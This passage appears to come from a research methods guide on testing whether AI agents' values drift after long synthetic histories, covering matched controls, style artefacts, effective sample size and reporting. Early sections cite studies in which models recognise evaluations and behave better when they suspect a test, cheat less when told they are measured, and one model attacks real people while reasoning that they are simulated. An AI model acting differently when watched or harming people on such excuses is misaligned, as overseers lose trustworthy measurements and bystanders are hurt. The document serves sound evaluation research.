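In the clearest comparison, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% from real use and 5.12% from simulations based on real conversations. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of format. It thus recognised evaluations much less often when the material was more realistic, but the researchers did not vary how uniform the text was. They also used real users' messages, which a synthetic history doesn't have.

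These rates measure what the model could detect when asked. Without being asked, it mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming and 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating. Searching the subject agent's reasoning for such remarks would therefore miss many cases in which it could have recognised the test.

A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the closest link between artificial-looking text and hidden behaviour. Researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training, including some for machine-generated text and for fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed the features for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that the model had been behaving better because the tests seemed fake.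 It is unknown whether 180 conversations with the same happy ending would also seem fake to a model.

#### Recognition does not always improve behaviour

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and the chart covers a single environment, but the difference between such closely related models is striking. A history that gave honest value scores with one model might not do so with its successor.

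Other evidence points the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was testing shifted their success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect objectives having opposite effects. In a value study, whether the agent suspects a test may therefore matter less than whether it can guess that the test is about its values, which is easy when a moral questionnaire comes straight after a tidy history.

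*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In later simulations, it often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Recognising a simulation can thus give a model an excuse to behave worse.

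Recognizing the test could therefore hide drift, exaggerate it or have no effect. If the agent gives the expected answers both before and after the history, the comparison won't show a real change. If the agent recognizes the test only because of the history, its second set of answers may look better than its first, and the researcher could mistake that for an improvement in values.

### What a null result covers

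One could argue that a simple history is still a fair first test because it is cheap to produce. If an agent's values change after months of polite conversations about dinner, that change is worth investigating before anyone pays for a more realistic history.

This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't make a null result general, because a history without quarrels or tool failures can't show how an agent responds to them. In an account of safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI writes that the most useful evaluations reflect the distribution and length of real runs. It built tests from failures it had observed in use, and found that improving performance on these tests led to safer behaviour after deployment.

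A null result also rules out less when fewer histories contain the event. Suppose a researcher gives 20 copies of an agent different 500-session histories, none of the copies drifts, and the tests would have detected any drift. If all 20 histories contained an unfair accusation, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance of drift above about 14% per history. At the synthetic rate of 0.2%, only about 13 histories would contain one, and the limit would rise to about 21%. If drift requires five accusations, probably none of the 20 histories would contain enough to cause it.

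The researcher should therefore report how many histories contained each kind of event, how severe the events were, and which model and writing style produced the histories. A finding of "no drift in 20 histories, 13 of which contained one mild accusation" is useful, but it can't support the much larger claim that six months of use does not change the agent's values.

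## Designing an experiment that separates drift from artefact

If the subject agent's value scores rise after a synthetic history, the cause could be the events, the way the generator wrote them, or just having a long text in the context. A before-and-after comparison can't tell these causes apart. Geng and colleagues tried to separate them by using embeddings to find and mask the sentences in their political readings that were closest in meaning to each survey question. The shifts did not consistently shrink. Grok 4's shift after conservative readings stayed between 83% and 90% whether they masked 10 sentences or 200. They conclude that the broader framing of the texts mattered more than the relevant passages, although the masked sentences may not be the ones that influenced the model.

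A better design gives each invented user at least two histories. One contains events that might change the agent's values. Another is a matched control with the same length, style and source, but without those events. The researcher then generates a more varied version of each history. They set the tests and limits for the text before seeing any value scores.

### Fixing the tests and the limits

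The first step is to specify the value test: the exact questions, the number of answers to sample for each, the scoring rule, and the single score that will decide the main result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers commit to model versions, settings and prompts, disclose their pilot tests, and mark which analyses they planned in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds a stricter safeguard. Its protocol was registered in March 2026 and applied to models released later, so the researchers couldn't have tuned it to those models. A value study could do the same with the subject agent's successor.

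The test should include choices as well as stated opinions, because a stable questionnaire score is not necessarily valid. The main finding of *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is that what models report about themselves diverges from what they do, even though their questionnaire scores were almost identical from run to run (correlations of at least 0.965).

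The researcher also needs to know how much the score changes when nothing has happened, because a shift no bigger than that isn't worth explaining. In *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), eight models took the same personality questionnaire twice with no event in between. The average change ranged from 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model, and life events produced larger changes.

The researcher then sets acceptance limits for the text, taken from real logs where possible. These might require a median user message of 5 to 20 words, at least six effective outcomes, and no more than five unplanned contradictions per 100 sessions. The deliberately uniform histories need separate limits. They should fall short on diversity but pass on length, facts and coherence, or the experiment will compare good text with bad text. Counting rejected histories by type is also useful. If the filter discards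 half of the histories with a quarrel and hardly any of the controls, the quarrels that remain will be unusually mild.

### A neutral control

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide a good model of a neutral control in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, MEMDRIFT, tests whether facts about a user's private life affect an agent's professional decisions. In one scenario, the agent's memory records that the user skims novels. The agent must then choose between quick and comprehensive validation when merging a large product catalogue into a live system, a choice that the user's reading habits should not affect.

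Dabas and colleagues ran eight models on 105 scenarios with no memories, then with five or six biased or neutral memories. Both kinds of memory were about everyday life, and they matched in structure, format, length and level of detail. The researchers used fixed rules to count the critical tool settings that had moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. Depending on the model, 38% to 83% of critical settings got worse with biased memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. They define drift as the difference between the two percentages, which ranged from 33 to 78 percentage points.

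If they had compared biased memories only with an empty memory, they would have counted the neutral share as part of the effect. That share is small here, but it may be larger for a history of 180 conversations, judging by the unrelated chats in Jain and colleagues' study.

MEMDRIFT also shows that the wording of a history can strongly affect the result. Its generator had access to the task when it wrote the biased memories, so some of them share words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". Dabas and colleagues therefore moved each set of memories to another scenario where there was no such overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. A value study runs the same risk if the history and the test questions share vocabulary. The method is more transferable than the size of the effect. The researchers refined each scenario over four attempts to produce as much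 drift as possible, so the rates show how far models can drift rather than how often they do.

#### Building the control for a history

An event schedule makes the control fairly simple to build. The researcher copies the schedule, replaces the relevant events with neutral ones of the same length, and leaves the text of every other session unchanged except for later references to the replaced events.

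The choice of replacement determines what the experiment can show. Suppose the event is an unfair accusation against the assistant. If the control replaces the accusation with a calm request for a recipe, any difference could come from the accusation or just from the user's anger. Making the user in the control equally angry, but with their landlord, isolates the effect of the accusation.

Generators tend to change more than the researcher asks for. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a model has learned which concepts go together, so an instruction to change one may also change others. For example, a generator that has to include an accusation may also make the same user ruder about recipes. This is difficult to correct statistically afterwards. According to *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), controlling for a detailed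 numerical description of the text also removes the difference under study, while a cruder description leaves some unwanted differences in place. It is easier to catch the problem early by testing whether a person or a classifier who sees only the ordinary sessions can tell which history they came from. If so, the histories differ in more than their events.

Models can change their answers in response to any edit, even one that alters only the attribute being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about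 the same share of the tokens. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical study, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant against such baselines. The method can still detect real effects, such as a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

For a synthetic history, this suggests a second control in which the generator rewords the neutral sessions without changing what happens in them. If rewording moves the value score as much as an accusation does, the experiment has not shown that the accusation itself has an effect. Yang and colleagues also found that comparing answer probabilities detects differences far better than counting changed answers. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same, but the fall may be the first sign of drift.

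### Two kinds of events in two kinds of text

The researcher runs the test and control histories, each with a fresh copy of the subject agent, and then runs both again, rewritten with more varied wording, openings and moods. The relevant events, their dates and their outcomes stay the same. Each invented user therefore has four histories.

In this invented example, the score measures how readily the agent defers to a user who is wrong, and every copy starts at 20.

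| | Uniform text | Varied text |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant events | 32 | 27 |
| Neutral events | 29 | 21 |
| Effect of the events | 3 | 6 |

A researcher with only the first history would report a rise of 12 points. But the control in the same uniform text rose by 9 without any relevant events, so only 3 of the 12 points can be attributed to the events. In varied text, the control rose by 1 point and the events added another 6. Uniformity therefore produced apparent drift in an agent to which nothing important had happened, and it hid real drift by halving the measured effect of the events.

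The second conclusion is much less secure. If the four averages are independent and each has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between any two has a standard error of about 1.4. The 8-point gap between the controls and the 6-point event effect are then both very clear. The claim that uniformity hid part of the effect depends on the difference between 6 and 3, which has a standard error of 2 and could easily be chance. Halving that standard error would take four times as many histories.

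The scale could also produce this pattern. If scores rarely go above 33, an agent already at 29 has little room to rise, and the events will seem weaker in uniform text. The researcher can check this by counting how many individual answers are already at the maximum, or by adding questions that are harder to score highly on.

#### Changing the style but not the events

The cleanest approach is to write both styles from the same schedule and then have someone label the events without knowing which version is which. Rewriting one version into the other takes less work but can change more than the style. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model asked to change only the sentiment of a text also tended to correct its typos, so a comparison with the original would have measured both changes.

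Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For a history, a model would first make the uniform text varied, then make the result uniform again, and the researcher would compare the two rewrites:

effect of variety = score after the varied rewrite − score after the rewrite back to uniform

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so corrections it always makes cancel out. Reber and colleagues proved that this gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they add to the score without altering the effect of anything else. The first condition may well fail here, because a model could delete details when making text uniform and invent them when making it varied. Writing both versions from the schedule is therefore safer when the budget allows it.

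### Further checks

**Shuffling the sessions.** The researcher should shuffle the timeline to check whether the score depends on where events fall. If it does, part of the effect may come from recency or from the agent's memory system. Shuffling whole weeks rather than single sessions helps keep related events in order, such as a leak and the landlord's repair. *MARS* (2026) describes a similar test in which an AI assistant faced the same 30 scenarios in eight random orders. The pass rate averaged 18.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, or about one scenario. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), task order caused more variation in one set of results (1.8) than random sampling of the model's answers did (1.1).

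The order in which records arrive can determine what an agent remembers. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a memory system the same records forwards and backwards. The system grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group, so the two memories had almost no records in common. When the system had discarded the one useful record, the agent answered 21% of questions correctly. Restoring it raised this to 88%, while adding a different record of equal length gave 28%. Uniform histories may be especially vulnerable, because a system that merges similar sessions will merge more of them and could discard the accusation along with 20 polite requests. Restoring a single record would also test which event moved a value score.

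A second model can write the same schedule, again with and without the relevant events. If the events have about the same effect, the first generator's style or traits are unlikely to explain it. If the effect disappears, the second generator may have written milder events, so it is worth comparing the severity of the two sets before attributing the original effect to the first generator.

The researcher can replace some ordinary sessions in both histories with real ones from a consenting user. The real sessions should appear in the same places in both histories, so that any change of style they introduce affects both equally. If the control's score then falls back towards its starting point, the synthetic sessions were probably raising it.

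Mixing in unrelated text works in the same way and matters most for fine-tuning, where even a small proportion of web text weakened the traces of narrow training. If the control's rise shrinks but the event effect remains, the rise was an artefact. If both shrink, the result is ambiguous.

**Testing again without the history.** Value drift is lasting by definition, so the researcher needs to check what remains once the history is removed. This test can't reveal drift in an agent that only had the history in its context. As Tallam (2026) points out in *Layered Mutability*, clearing everything gives the model exactly the input it had at the start, so any difference is sampling noise. The test is useful for an agent with a memory store, where the researcher first removes the transcripts but keeps the agent's notes, then removes the notes as well. The second removal must also include any summaries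 and general rules the memory system has made from episodes, as in the systems Lam and colleagues describe. A fine-tuned agent keeps its changed weights, so it is enough to test it in a fresh session with no reminder of the history.

Tallam's experiments show why this check also needs a neutral control. In the first, Tallam gave an agent a self-description that favoured quick, confident action, let it accumulate memories, then restored the original description but kept the memories. A judge model's score for the decisive style was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the reversal, so 0.68 of the shift survived. In the second, the memories were 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to decisiveness. GPT-4o mini's answers were still about as far from baseline with these memories and the original description (an embedding distance of 0.149) as with the edited description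 and no memories (0.153). Both distances include some ordinary variation between sampled answers. Tallam acknowledges that the second experiment can't distinguish a surviving change from a general reaction to extra text.

There is little evidence on how long such shifts last. Geng and colleagues measured theirs immediately after the reading. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, 62.6% to 85.3% of the larger changes kept their direction after three unrelated turns of conversation. But about half would do so by chance, and three turns is a very short delay for a six-month study.

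The experiment should check that the agent used its history, because a flat score may mean only that the agent ignored what it read. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the past experience available to agents that learn from earlier tasks. Performance usually fell when they replaced full records of past tasks with irrelevant ones. But when they replaced the agents' summarized lessons with meaningless symbols, performance often barely changed. An agent that keeps its history as notes could therefore score the same after a year of quarrels because the notes have little influence on its answers.

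The researcher can also ask factual questions about the history, such as whether the landlord ever replied. Another history can include something that should clearly change the score, such as a user repeatedly telling the agent never to contradict them. If the score still doesn't change, the test or the memory system is too insensitive for a null result to mean much.

### How many histories there really are

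A researcher who generates 100 histories with one model does not have 100 independent samples. All of them share the generator's habits, so if those habits happen to raise the score, they raise it in all 100. The effective sample size is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of histories and r is the correlation between the results of two histories from the same generator, which equals the share of the total variation that comes from differences between generators. With 100 histories and an r of 0.1, the effective sample is 100 / 10.9, or about 9. With 1,000 histories it is only 9.9, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of observations needed. At an r of 0.1, an effective sample of 9 takes 81 histories, and no finite number of histories gives an effective sample of 10.

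This penalty applies to claims about synthetic histories in general or about real use. If the researcher claims only that this generator's histories change the agent, the choice of generator adds no uncertainty, and the 100 histories provide much more evidence.

Adding generators helps far more than adding histories. Ten histories from each of ten generators have an effective size of 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53, provided the generators are independent, which models from the same company probably aren't. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same kind of loss in benchmark scores. The score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each.

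The value of r can't come from a single generator, since one source gives no information about how much sources differ. When Qiu resampled whole sources to estimate the uncertainty of coding scores, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two sources and never with one. Estimating r therefore requires a small pilot with several generators. The r of 0.1 used here is only an illustration. Qiu's pilot estimates were 0.74 for maths templates and 0.037 for software projects.

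Even ten generators are few for standard statistical tests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% may have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. With so few generators, it makes sense to show each one's result as well as the average.

Repeated answers add even less information than repeated histories. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. The researcher should average all the answers an agent gives after one history and treat the average as one observation.

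#### What cancels in a matched comparison

Matched controls reduce this problem. If a generator's politeness adds 9 points to both the test and the control history, subtracting one score from the other removes those points. The relevant r is then the correlation between the differences, which is usually smaller. If it is 0.01, 100 matched pairs have an effective sample size of about 50.

Some effects don't cancel. A generator that softens every accusation reduces the event effect itself in all 100 pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparable pattern for differences between pairs of models on exam questions. The correlation within a subject was typically 0.001, but it reached 0.036 for one pair whose gap came mostly from particular subjects. With hundreds of questions per subject, the higher correlation made the required sample about 31 times as large.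 The pilot should therefore estimate r from the differences between test and control, not from the raw scores.

### Reading the results

The four scores can form several patterns. In this table, "test" means the history with relevant events.

| Result | Most likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Test and control rise equally in uniform text, and neither rises in varied text | Apparent drift caused by uniformity | Vary one shared feature at a time to find the cause |
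| Test exceeds control by a similar amount in both styles | The events changed the score | Test again without the history |
| Test exceeds control only in varied text | Uniformity hides the effect | Rule out a ceiling on the score |
| Test exceeds control only in uniform text | The effect depends on the style, perhaps because the events stand out more | Use another generator |
| All four rise equally | The length of the history or the generator's traits | Use another generator and a shorter history |
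| Nothing changes | No effect, or the agent ignored the history | Ask about the history and try a blunt event |

Only the second pattern is good evidence of value drift, and only if the difference lasts after the history is removed. Real results will often fall between the rows, as the invented scores do. In those scores, the events matter in both styles, but the uniform text also has a large effect of its own.

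### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge the result:

- the value test and its scoring rule, the date the researcher fixed them, and how much the score changes on a retest with no history
- the exact versions of the generator and the subject agent, with all prompts and sampling settings
- whether the agent had the history in its context, in a memory store or as training data
- the acceptance limits, and how many test and control histories failed them
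- the diversity scores of each set of histories beside those of the human comparison text
- the number, dates and severity of the relevant events, and what replaced them in the control
- the average and uncertainty for all four combinations, not only the differences
- the number of generators, invented users and histories, and the estimated r
- the outcome of every further check, including any that the researcher planned but did not run
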